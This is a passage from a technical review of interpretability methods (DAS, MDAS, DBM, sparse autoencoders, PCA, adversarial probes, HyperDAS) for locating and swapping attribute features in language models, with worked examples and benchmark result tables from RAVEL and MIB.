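| Average | 8.8 | 90.2 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Two of the four DAS features change almost everything about the verb, and the other two change very little. Averaging the four scores makes DAS look half successful at both tasks, when each feature fails at one of them.

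An experimenter could produce the same illusion by tossing a coin, replacing everything on heads and doing nothing on tails. If the replacement transferred every attribute perfectly, both scores would be about 48, and so would their harmonic mean. That is three times the harmonic mean for MDAS, even though the procedure reveals nothing about the model. The plain average avoids this problem because mixing two interventions can never raise it above the better of the two. This is a good reason to keep it, as long as readers know that its floor is about 48.

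An experimenter who prefers the harmonic mean should calculate it from each feature's two scores before averaging across features. The smaller of the two scores is another strict summary.

| Summary of the results on new verbs | Doing nothing | MDAS | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 47.6 | 49.5 | 51.8 |
| Harmonic mean of the averaged scores | 0 | 16 | 52 |
| Harmonic mean per feature, then averaged | 0 | 15 | 24 |
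| Minimum per feature, then averaged | 0 | 9 | 14 |

The last two rows compare the methods more accurately. DAS is somewhat ahead, and neither method found features that isolate an attribute of a new verb. The minimum also has a weakness, since it ignores any improvement in the larger score.

Reporting both scores for each feature avoids having to choose a formula for combining them. It can also reveal instability that their average hides. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained each of its autoencoders five times from different random starting points. In one configuration, the Cause score had a mean of 0.698 and a standard deviation of 0.018 across runs, and the Isolation score had a mean of 0.736 and a standard deviation of 0.021. If the two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. The paper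 reports 0.009, which suggests that runs with a higher Cause score tended to have a lower Isolation score. Five runs are too few to be sure, but the balance between the two scores seems to have varied more from run to run than the combined score indicates.

The names of these scores vary between papers, so comparing figures requires checking the definitions. Karvonen and colleagues follow RAVEL, where Cause and Isolation are the two component scores and the disentanglement score is their average. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the same suite but swaps two of the names, using "disentangle" for preserving the other attribute and "isolation" for the combined score. The paper focuses on "disentangle" because it varies least when the autoencoder is retrained. The spreads above suggest that the least variable score is the average rather than either component, so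 the paper may have analysed the combined score but misdescribed it.

### Feature size and the trade-off

The swap formula also shows why the two scores tend to move in opposite directions. If W has no rows, the formula returns the base activation unchanged, which is the do-nothing baseline. If W has 4,096 rows, WᵀW equals the identity matrix and the formula returns the source activation, which is full replacement. All other linear subspaces lie between these extremes. A larger subspace brings in more of Tokyo's activation, so it is more likely to include both whatever the model uses for the continent and information about the language.

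Huang and colleagues tested each of their methods with features that ranged from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Larger features generally had higher Cause scores and lower Isolation scores. For DAS and MDAS, they tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and kept the one with the highest Disentangle score on the development set. Larger sizes, such as 512 or 2,048, did better for most attributes. The choice of summary score therefore affects which features are selected as well as how they are reported. They might have chosen a different size if they had selected for the lower of the Cause and Isolation scores.

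Percentages of dimensions are hard to compare between types of featurizer, because most units in a sparse autoencoder are inactive at any moment. In one of the autoencoders that Chaudhary and Geiger tested on GPT-2 small, about 98% of the units were inactive on these prompts. The country feature covered only 1.5% of all the units but roughly 70% of the active ones.

A single pair of scores can't show whether one method is better than another or only uses a feature of a different size. On new cities, the DAS continent feature had a Cause score of 86.4 and an Isolation score of 67.3, while the MDAS feature had 69.2 and 92.1. MDAS has the higher average, but DAS changes the continent more often. To compare the methods fairly, an experimenter can train each at several sizes and plot Cause against Isolation. If a smaller DAS feature also reached an Isolation score of 92, its Cause score would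 show whether MDAS had found a better feature or only one that changes less. Points with the same average lie on a diagonal line. The line for an average of 48 passes through the do-nothing baseline, so a useful method has to be above it. Someone who needs to edit one fact without side effects would compare the methods where Isolation is high, while someone who wants to find everything the model uses for the continent would compare them where Cause is high.

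## Finding the feature to intervene on

The scores can be calculated for any feature, so the remaining problem is to find a good one. The methods that Huang and colleagues compared differ mainly in the information they use during training. They range from methods that use only the model's activations to methods that use the correct answer to every kind of swap the benchmark later scores.

### Featurizers trained without labels

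Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For Llama2-7B this gives 4,096 directions, and the featurizer expresses each activation as its position along them. Huang and colleagues first rescaled every neuron to mean zero and variance one, and reversed the rescaling after the swap.

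PCA doesn't identify which components encode the continent, so Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the continent from the new coordinates. They used an L1 penalty, a term added to the loss that is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty drives most weights to zero, and the coordinates whose weights stay above a small threshold form the feature. The featurizer is unsupervised, but the classifier needs attribute labels.

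At all four penalty strengths tested, the classifier mostly selected the leading components. Those components capture whatever differs most between the prompts, which need not be the target attribute. If the features for continent and language consist mainly of the same components, swapping either will have much the same effect. Most attributes scored highest with the largest feature, and swapping that feature is closest to replacing the whole activation.

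A sparse autoencoder can use more coordinates than the activation has neurons. The ones that Huang and colleagues trained had 16,384 units, called latents, four times the number of neurons. An encoder converts an activation h into latents f, and a decoder converts them back into an approximation ĥ:

f = ReLU( U(h − c) + a )

ĥ = V f + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖ + ‖f‖₁

The autoencoder learns the matrices U and V and the vectors a and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the latents, which favours solutions where most latents are zero. For each entity type, Huang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention entities from the training set. They then selected latents with the same kind of classifier they used for PCA.

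This selection step can fail even if the latents are good. A latent that is active only for French cities is strong evidence that a city is in Europe, so the classifier may include it in the continent feature. Swapping that feature would then change the country too. The L1 penalty also makes the classifier less likely to select several latents that carry the same information. The omitted latents keep their values for Paris, so the model may still answer "Europe".

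*MIB* selects coordinates by how well swapping them works, using a trained mask instead of a classifier. It applies the same procedure to neurons, principal components and the latents of publicly available autoencoders.

### Reconstruction error

A short calculation shows how much an autoencoder alters the activation in an empty swap. Let b be the Paris activation, f its latents and e the reconstruction error, so that b = V f + c + e. If f* is the same list of latents with some values copied from Tokyo, the swap gives:

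new activation = V f* + c = b − e + V(f* − f)

If the experimenter copies nothing, f* equals f and the result is b − e instead of b. In the two-neuron example from the first section, the Paris activation is (7, 1), and its continent and language readings are both 5. If an autoencoder reconstructs this activation as (6, 1), the continent reading falls to 4.4 and the language reading to 4.2, even though the experimenter copied nothing from Tokyo.

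Some of this error is systematic, because making every latent slightly smaller reduces the penalty by more than it initially adds to the reconstruction error. Training therefore tends to produce reconstructions that are too small. An experimenter can add e back after the swap, so that an empty swap changes nothing. But e comes from the Paris activation, so any information about the continent that the autoencoder missed will still be for Paris.

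The other methods don't have this problem. PCA and DAS only rotate the activation, which is reversible apart from rounding, and methods that select neurons don't transform it at all.

### The adversarial probe

The relaxed linear adversarial probe uses attribute labels to find the feature itself. Its algorithm comes from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), which aims to remove a concept from a model's activations. It looks for a subspace whose removal prevents a linear classifier from predicting the attribute:

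min over θ, max over W, of the sum of CE( θᵀ(I − WᵀW)h, A(E) )

As in the swap formula, the k rows of W are perpendicular directions, and (I − WᵀW)h is the activation minus its part inside the subspace. θ denotes the classifier's weights. CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct answer. It is 0 when that probability is 100% and rises without limit as the probability approaches zero.

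Training alternates between both sides of this formula:

1. Hold the subspace fixed and adjust the classifier to predict the attribute better from what remains.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and adjust the subspace to make those predictions worse.
3. Move the adjusted matrix to the nearest one in the permitted set.

The third step is needed because most small changes to a projection matrix such as WᵀW produce a matrix that is no longer a projection. During training, the algorithm therefore permits partial removal, such as removing half of what lies along each of two directions. Formally, it permits any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k. When training ends, it converts the result into a true k-dimensional subspace.

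*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) describes the same procedure as a game between a projection and a classifier, and concentrates on removing a single direction. Huang and colleagues removed between 32 and 2,048 directions, then swapped the subspace instead of erasing it. The reasoning is that if no linear classifier can predict the continent after the subspace is removed, the subspace must contain all the information about the continent that such a classifier could use.

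The subspace that the algorithm removes may contain much more than the continent, however. In the two-neuron example, Paris has a language reading of 5 and Tokyo has one of −5. After the algorithm removes the continent direction, a classifier can still use the language reading to tell which city is in Asia. To prevent this, the algorithm has to remove the direction along which the two activations differ. Swapping along that direction turns the Paris activation into the Tokyo activation, so it changes the language as well as the continent. With hundreds of cities, the correlation between language and continent is weaker, but language still helps predict the continent.

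The method can also miss the features that later layers use, because it never runs the rest of the model. It finds what a linear classifier could read from the activation, which may be different. This would explain why the probe's continent feature changed the answer in only 21% of cases.

### Differential Binary Masking

The remaining methods learn from counterfactual labels, which are the answers the model should give after a swap. During training, the experimenter makes many swaps, compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the feature. This requires pairs of prompts and gradients calculated through the later layers of the model. The gradients measure how a small change in the feature would affect the answer.

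Differential Binary Masking (DBM) learns which neurons to swap. Each neuron has one trainable number m, and during training its new value is a mixture:

new value = (1 − σ(m/T)) × base value + σ(m/T) × source value

σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. T is a temperature that Huang and colleagues lowered from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷ during training. If m is 0.01, the neuron initially takes 73% of its value from the source. By the end it takes practically all of it. If m is −0.01, the share falls from 27% to practically nothing. The gradual change is necessary because gradients can't adjust a choice that is strictly yes or no.

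The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's answer and the counterfactual label, plus a penalty meant to keep the number of swapped neurons small. The published formula penalises the absolute value of m, which is lowest when m is zero and the neuron is half-swapped. A reimplementation would do better to penalise σ(m/T), which favours leaving neurons unswapped.

DBM can fail simply because it is limited to whole neurons. With two neurons there are only four possible masks.

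| Neurons swapped | Continent reading (target 10) | Language reading (target 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| First | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 13 | −1 |
| Both | 10 | −5 |

None of the masks gives the required result, and more training can't help.

*MIB* also uses the abbreviation DBM, but for "desiderata-based masking". The principle is the same, except that the mask can cover principal components or autoencoder latents as well as neurons.

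### Distributed Alignment Search

DAS overcomes this limit by learning directions instead of choosing neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces it with a tiny network whose workings are fully known. The network determines whether two inputs are both true. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8.

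Suppose the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). Replacing the first input with the source's should change the answer to "true". The hidden neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". If the experimenter first rotates the neurons back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate combines both neurons and is exactly the first input. Swapping that coordinate gives the neurons a sum of 1.88, and the answer changes to "true".

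In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS starts with random perpendicular directions and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise:

L_Cause = CE( II(F, x, x′), A(E′) )

The symbols mean the same as in the Cause score. The cross-entropy uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers after the swap. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the directions change.

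Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With the best subspaces, the network gave the right answer after 100% of swaps, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by exhaustive search. Both figures are for training data and are the best of three runs. RAVEL is a harder test because it scores features on new entities or new templates.

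The experimenter has to choose the size of the subspace before training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this choice with a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns the size through masks that gradually become all-or-nothing, much like those in DBM. Huang and colleagues instead trained subspaces of four sizes and compared them.

DAS finds only features that a rotation can separate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method more generally as learning an invertible function that separates the variables. Geiger and colleagues note that non-linear functions would work in principle but are harder to implement efficiently.

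The larger problem for RAVEL is that L_Cause measures whether an intervention changes the target attribute, but not whether it leaves the others alone. Replacing the whole activation can produce a low loss, and the loss does not penalize a feature that changes the language along with the continent.

### Adding isolation to the loss

The multi-task versions of both methods, MDBM and MDAS, add the missing half. Huang and colleagues introduced them with RAVEL. For every other attribute B, the loss includes prompts that ask about B, and the label is the base entity's own value:

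L_Iso(B) = CE( II(F, x, x′), B(E) )

L = L_Cause + the average of L_Iso(B) over every attribute B other than A

A city has five attributes besides its continent, so each has a weight of one fifth in the loss. MDBM trains a mask on this loss, and MDAS trains a subspace. MDBM generally worked better without the penalty on the number of neurons, because unnecessary swaps already tend to increase the isolation loss.

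The two-neuron example can show a full training step of MDAS. Suppose the later layers give "Asia" a probability of σ(continent reading − 7.5) and "French" a probability of σ(language reading). With the normal Paris activation, these probabilities are 8% and 99%. The subspace has one direction, which starts as (1, 0), the first neuron.

1. The experimenter runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and saves the activation (2, 11).
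2. The prompts "Paris is in the continent of" and "People in Paris speak" both produce the activation (7, 1). Swapping along the current direction changes it to (2, 1).
3. The continent reading is now 2, so "Asia" has a probability of 0.4% and L_Cause is 5.5. The language reading is 1, so "French" has a probability of 73% and L_Iso is 0.3. The total is 5.8.
4. The gradient shows that turning the direction towards the second neuron reduces both losses. With a step size of 0.05, the direction turns by 14 degrees to (0.97, 0.24), and the total loss falls to 4.4.

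Repeating these steps turns the direction until the loss stops falling. The table also shows the direction DAS would reach on the same pair.

| Direction | Continent reading | Language reading | Probability of "Asia" | Probability of "French" | MDAS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (first neuron) | 2 | 1 | 0.4% | 73% | 5.8 |
| After one step of MDAS | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.3% | 97% | 4.4 |
| End of MDAS training | 11.5 | 4.0 | 98% | 98% | 0.04 |
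| End of DAS training | 13.1 | 0 | 99.6% | 50% | 0.70 |
| True continent direction | 10 | 5 | 92% | 99% | 0.09 |

Without the isolation loss, DAS finds a direction 32 degrees away from the true continent direction. Tokyo differs from Paris more in language than in continent, and DAS includes part of the language difference in its direction because doing so raises the continent reading. The probability of "French" is then at most 50%.

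MDAS gets much closer to the true direction but is still 9 degrees off, and its loss is lower there than in the true direction. The error can't be detected from one pair of cities. Other source cities combine continent and language differently, so training on many pairs should bring the direction closer to the true one.

In Llama2-7B, a 128-dimensional subspace has 524,288 trainable numbers, and the gradient passes back through all the layers between the swap and the answer. Huang and colleagues reduced the computation by learning only the directions inside the subspace, whereas the original DAS learns a complete rotation, which would take almost 17 million numbers.

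MDAS can also fail by changing too little, as its results on new verbs showed. *Bucketing the Good Apples* reports a similar failure when MDAS was used to change a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out examples, the swaps gave the right answer only 14.3% of the time.

To see where the feature worked, the paper grouped cities whose swaps succeeded in both directions. The two groups that stood out were English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with a success rate of about 98%. The paper concludes that MDAS achieved isolation by collapsing the representation of language into a few coarse clusters. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer as "English", so a feature that did nothing would also pass. The high success rates therefore don't show that the feature captured even English and Spanish.

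### Settings and cost

Huang and colleagues ran all the methods on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. They tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, out of 4,096, for the adversarial probe, DAS and MDAS. Unlike DAS and MDAS, the probe usually did best with the two smallest sizes on attributes that a linear classifier could predict well.

| Method | What it learns from | Main settings | Stated training time |
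|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Activations, plus attribute labels for selection | Four L1 penalty strengths | Not given |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from 100,000 sentences per entity type, plus attribute labels for selection | 16,384 latents | 100 seconds per 100,000 examples |
| Adversarial probe | Activations with attribute labels | 32 to 2,048 dimensions | 1 hour per 100 iterations at 128 dimensions |
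| DBM and MDBM | Swaps with counterfactual labels | Penalty of about 0.001 for DBM, usually none for MDBM | 35 seconds per 1,000 examples |
| DAS and MDAS | Swaps with counterfactual labels | 32 to 2,048 dimensions | About 50 seconds per 1,000 examples at 128 dimensions |

Per example, MDAS takes about 50 times as long as the autoencoder. The autoencoder's time excludes running Llama2-7B to collect the activations, but training the autoencoder doesn't require passing gradients through Llama2-7B. One autoencoder also covers every attribute of an entity type, while MDAS needs a separate subspace for each attribute.

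With 10,000 training examples, one pass of MDAS at 128 dimensions takes a little over eight minutes. Trying four sizes at all 32 layers for RAVEL's 23 attributes would require 2,944 runs, or about 17 days at that speed. An experimenter can reduce the number of runs by using a single size to choose the layer before trying the others.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports memory use for Llama3-8B. The model needs 16 GB, and MDAS adds 4.1 GB for each attribute, so training MDAS on all 23 attributes at once would take about 110 GB. The paper's method, HyperDAS, trains one additional network that takes a description of the attribute as input, such as "the country of a city", and selects both the tokens and the subspace to swap. It needs 68 GB for all 23 attributes, but about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS when both train on a city's country.

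### Training on the score

The MDAS loss is essentially a smooth version of the Disentangle score. L_Cause falls as the model becomes more likely to give the answers that the Cause score counts, and L_Iso does the same for the Isolation score. The MDAS loss and the Disentangle score both weight their two halves equally and average over the other attributes.

Of the other methods, only MDBM trains on both halves, and PCA and sparse autoencoders train on neither. Part of MDAS's lead therefore comes from its supervision. Testing on new entities or templates shows whether the feature generalises, but it doesn't remove this advantage, because the test uses the same kinds of swap and question as the training.

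Training on the score can also reward shortcuts. Sun and colleagues realised that HyperDAS could score well by checking which attribute the prompt asks about, then intervening only if it was the target. This would satisfy both halves of the test without separating any attributes, so they hid the question from HyperDAS. MDAS is less exposed to this shortcut because it uses the same subspace for every prompt. Sun and colleagues also warn that a powerful supervised method may add information to the model instead of finding what is already there.

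Some comparisons between methods are fairer than others. MDAS and MDBM minimise the same loss, so a difference in their scores mainly reflects the advantage of directions over individual neurons. DAS and MDAS both learn subspaces, so comparing them shows what the isolation loss adds. When MDAS beats an autoencoder with latents selected by a classifier, either the featurizer or the selection could be responsible. Selecting the latents with a mask trained on both losses would give the selection the same supervision as MDAS, but the autoencoder would still have learned those latents without labels.

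## Comparing the methods' results

Later comparisons start from the results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 for Llama2-7B. These results cover seven methods and all five entity types, but only one model, with one run per method. In the table, the first number in each pair is the Disentangle score on new entities (Entity split) and the second is the score on new templates (Context split).

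| Method | City | Laureate | Verb | Object | Occupation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 73.4 / 70.6 | 60.8 / 69.2 | 49.5 / 53.8 | 60.9 / 73.4 | 56.0 / 60.9 | 60.1 / 65.6 |
| DAS | 62.1 / 58.0 | 55.5 / 46.5 | 51.8 / 53.9 | 61.1 / 71.5 | 51.8 / 56.6 | 56.5 / 57.3 |
| MDBM | 61.8 / 56.6 | 52.3 / 54.7 | 47.1 / 47.3 | 56.7 / 62.2 | 50.8 / 48.5 | 53.7 / 53.9 |
| DBM | 56.8 / 51.8 | 57.8 / 56.0 | 43.4 / 42.0 | 54.4 / 57.5 | 48.3 / 41.7 | 52.2 / 49.8 |
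| Adversarial probe | 48.9 / 48.5 | 55.8 / 60.1 | 41.9 / 40.0 | 50.6 / 56.5 | 46.9 / 49.1 | 48.8 / 50.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 52.8 / 50.4 | 48.2 / 42.0 | 48.1 / 44.8 | 52.7 / 54.9 | 41.1 / 42.0 | 48.6 / 46.8 |
| PCA | 38.7 / 35.8 | 36.0 / 33.2 | 41.3 / 36.9 | 43.3 / 48.0 | 38.1 / 41.7 | 39.5 / 39.1 |
| Doing nothing (estimate) | 48.6 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 47.7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that more supervision gives better results, which is roughly right. The four methods that learn from swaps have the highest averages on new entities, and the two multi-task versions beat the originals on both splits. But on new templates, the adversarial probe, which isn't trained on the results of swaps, scores slightly higher than DBM. The probe and the sparse autoencoder score almost the same on new entities, but the autoencoder does better on cities and verbs, and the probe does better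 on laureates and occupations.

### Where MDAS gets its lead

MDAS scores highest in seven of the ten combinations of entity type and split. DAS scores highest in the other three, which are verbs on both splits and new physical objects. Two of those three are practically ties, with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 points.

The isolation loss helps some entity types much more than others. On new entities, MDAS beats DAS by 11.3 points on cities, 5.3 on laureates and 4.2 on occupations, but scores 2.3 points lower on verbs. Cities account for about 60% of MDAS's overall gain. The two halves of the score for new cities show what the loss does there. The last column averages the lower of the two scores across attributes.

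| Method (new cities) | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle | Lower score, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 57.1 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 51.3 |
| MDBM | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| DBM | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 49.6 |

Adding the isolation loss to DAS, which gives MDAS, raises Isolation by 38.5 points and lowers Cause by 15.9. The change is largest for the country feature. Intervening on it preserved the other attributes in only 30% of cases with DAS and in 83% with MDAS, while its Cause score fell from 84 to 66.

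By the stricter measure in the last column, MDAS is level with MDBM, which can only choose whole neurons. MDAS scores about 3 points lower on Cause but 26 points higher on Isolation, a trade most users would accept. On new cities, MDAS is no better than MDBM at changing the target attribute, so the advantage of directions over neurons is almost entirely that they cause fewer side effects.

### Why DAS does badly on laureates

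In the Nobel laureate results, DAS scores below DBM and the adversarial probe on new laureates. On new templates, it scores slightly below making no intervention.

Two attributes, the year of the prize and the year of birth, cause most of this. No method transferred a birth year to a new laureate in more than 2.3% of cases. DBM's birth-year feature changed almost nothing, so it had a Cause score of 0.3 and an Isolation score of 98.6, which gives a Disentangle score of about 49. DAS has no isolation loss to penalize changes to the other attributes, so its birth-year feature disturbed them without transferring the year, and its Disentangle score was 37.5. Without the two year attributes, DAS averages 69.6 on new laureates, ahead of DBM at 64.5 and the probe at 63.3.

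The failure is worse on new templates, where the DAS feature for birth year produced the right year in 7.5% of cases and preserved the other attributes in only 13.9%. A swap that does so badly on both tests has mostly damaged the activation. The failure also inflates the apparent benefit of the isolation loss, because laureates account for more than half of MDAS's 8.3-point lead over DAS on new templates. Even without the two years, the probe beats DAS on this split by about 6 points, so its good result doesn't come only from changing little.

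### One run and an unclear choice of layer

Huang and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose the layer. Their main text reports the best test score over all layers, which slightly inflates the results. According to their appendix, they tuned each method's settings on the development set and ran the test once, at a fixed layer for each entity type.

The second procedure is sounder, but it doesn't specify which data were used to pick the layers. Layer 16, the layer used for cities, is also where MDAS best separates a city's country from its other attributes. If it was chosen for that reason, the other methods may have done better at other layers.

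Neither problem is likely to overturn MDAS's 11-point lead on cities, but both matter more for the small gaps. Each method was run only once, so how much the scores would change if the training were repeated is unknown. The order of DAS and MDAS on verbs and objects is therefore uncertain, as is the order of the autoencoder and the probe.

### HyperDAS: learning where to intervene

All seven methods swap at the last token of the entity's name. Sun and colleagues argue that this assumption is convenient but doesn't hold for every entity. HyperDAS instead uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures another computation, to choose both the tokens and the subspace.

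1. The hypernetwork is a Transformer with eight blocks. It reads a description of the target attribute. In each block it can also look at the activations of the target model, Llama3-8B, for the base and source prompts. It condenses all this into one vector.
2. It uses that vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token. Each base token also has the option of staying as it is.
3. It uses the same vector to construct a subspace of 128 dimensions out of 4,096.
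4. It swaps that subspace between the chosen tokens, and Llama3-8B finishes its answer.

Like DBM, HyperDAS makes its yes-or-no choices gradual during training, replacing each base activation with a weighted mixture of that activation and the source activations. At test time, it pairs a source token with a base token only if that pairing has the highest score for both tokens, so each source token supplies at most one base token.

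For the subspace, HyperDAS starts from one shared matrix W₀ and reflects it:

H = I − 2vvᵀ / (vᵀv)

W = W₀H

The hypernetwork produces the vector v. Multiplying by H reflects every direction across the plane perpendicular to v. Reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the rows of W stay perpendicular to each other, as the swap formula requires.

The two-neuron example from the first section shows how one matrix can serve several attributes. Let W₀ have the single row (1, 0), the first neuron. The reflected row is (0.6, 0.8), the continent direction, if the hypernetwork produces v = (1, −2), and (0.8, −0.6), the language direction, if it produces v = (1, 3).

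One reflection has a much weaker effect with 128 rows. It leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged. The subspaces for any two attributes are reflections of the same original, so they must share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. When HyperDAS targets a city's language, it also swaps the dimensions that language shares with country, yet it usually leaves the country unchanged. It must therefore separate the two attributes through the one or two remaining directions or through the choice of tokens.

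An ablation on cities suggests that HyperDAS needs its subspace as well as its choice of tokens. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace, so HyperDAS had to swap whole activations at the tokens it chose. It learned to leave the answer unchanged, which lowered its Cause score from 70.8 to 0.8 and raised its Isolation score from 93.9 to 97.4. When they instead blocked the hypernetwork's access to the prompts while it encoded the description, the Disentangle score fell only from 82.4 to 76.1.

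### What HyperDAS scored

Sun and colleagues trained a separate HyperDAS for each of the five entity types, and one for all five together. Their main results compare HyperDAS only with MDAS, which still intervened at the last token of the entity's name. One additional plot includes an autoencoder. Each pair in the table is the Cause score followed by the Isolation score, at the best layer between 10 and 15.

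| Entity type (Llama3-8B) | MDAS | HyperDAS, asymmetric | HyperDAS, symmetric | Asymmetric, all types together | Symmetric, all types together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 | 58.8 / 90.5 | 16.8 / 94.7 |
| Laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 | 47.6 / 92.0 | 2.0 / 98.8 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 | 75.7 / 82.1 | 6.1 / 97.3 |
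| Object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 | 92.9 / 94.5 | 21.6 / 99.3 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 | 86.9 / 95.8 | 13.6 / 97.8 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 | 80.7 | 54.8 |

The asymmetric version has the highest average, 8.7 points above MDAS. Most of the gain comes from verbs (19 points) and cities (15.5 points). On laureates, the two methods differ by half a point.

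The symmetric and asymmetric versions of HyperDAS differ in where they read and write a value. If the model stores a city's country in one place, both operations should use that place. The symmetric version encourages this by randomly swapping the roles of base and source while it scores the pairings. The asymmetric version does not do this, and for three-token city names it reads from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but mostly writes to the second-to-last token of the base name.

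This weakens the asymmetric version as evidence of where a fact is stored. The symmetric version is easier to interpret, but on average it beats MDAS by less than a point. On cities it has the highest Disentangle score of all, at 83.9, but on verbs it scores only 62.6, well below MDAS. A single symmetric network handling all five entity types learned to change very little.

Sun and colleagues also show that a flexible method can easily appear to succeed. They trained three versions of HyperDAS on occupations, with different penalties for pairing one source token with several base tokens. All three reached about 94% when they could use weighted mixtures of tokens. The version with no penalty copied the last token of the source name into most of the base prompt, and the version with too large a penalty blended all the source activations together. Both failed when the test required one-to-one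 pairings. Even the final version chose more than one pair of tokens in 53% of cases. They add that HyperDAS can only find attributes that the model stores in linear subspaces.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the 2024 table. The training and test sets share no prompts, but the training set includes all 3,552 cities in RAVEL, so every test city also appears in training. The test therefore resembles the Context split and doesn't measure how well the methods generalize to new entities. The data also leave out three attributes, including the definition and pronunciation of verbs. Verbs keep only the past tense and the third-person singular, so the Isolation score for each checks just one other attribute.

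MDAS does much better on verbs here, and the choice of attributes doesn't explain why. For the same two attributes, it averaged 46.5 on Llama2-7B with new templates, compared with 77 on Llama3-8B. The model, training data and filtering all changed between the two studies, so we can't tell which was responsible. The HyperDAS and MDAS scores from this study can be compared with each other, but not with the DAS, DBM or PCA scores from 2024.

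### Does the order hold for other variables?

RAVEL covers only facts about entities. *MIB* has a track for methods that locate any intermediate value a model might compute (a "causal variable"). The benchmark's general description lists four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The causal variable track adds a fifth, the city part of RAVEL.

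The experimenter first writes down a simple algorithm that the model may be following. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct. The source question labels its options E, Z, F and L, and the third is correct. If the experimenter swaps in the source question's position, the model should answer "C", the third letter in the base question. If the experimenter swaps in the source question's letter, the model should answer "F".

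The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The table shows this score for the answer-position variable, averaged over all layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. The simple multiple-choice questions give the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), while ARC (Easy) consists of school science questions.

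| Method | Simple, Gemma-2 2B | Simple, Llama-3.1 8B | Simple, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | ARC, Gemma-2 2B | ARC, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 54 (100) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| Mask on autoencoder latents | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | – | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |
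| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) |

These scores have a different floor from RAVEL's. *MIB* averages over pairs that differ in position, in letters or in both. When only the letters differ, swapping the position shouldn't change the answer, so an intervention that does nothing would score about 33.

DAS has the highest average in every column. Its lead is smaller at the best layer, where even the whole-activation swap reaches 99 in Qwen-2.5. This can happen if a token's activation at some layer holds the position but not yet the letter. The method then has little to separate, so the choice of featurizer hardly matters. The figures for the simple questions are imprecise because that test set has only 50 questions, each worth 2 points, while the ARC test set has 1,188.

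The autoencoders do worst. Even at their best layer, they score below the whole-activation swap in all four columns where they have a result. This is stronger evidence against them than the 2024 ranking, because *MIB* selects latents with a trained mask instead of a classifier and adds the reconstruction error back after each swap. Better autoencoders than these public ones might still score higher, and later studies examine this in more detail.

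The city task gives a similar order. These are the scores at the best layer:

| Method | Gemma-2: continent | Gemma-2: country | Gemma-2: language | Llama-3.1: continent | Llama-3.1: country | Llama-3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask on neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask on principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Mask on autoencoder latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
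| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

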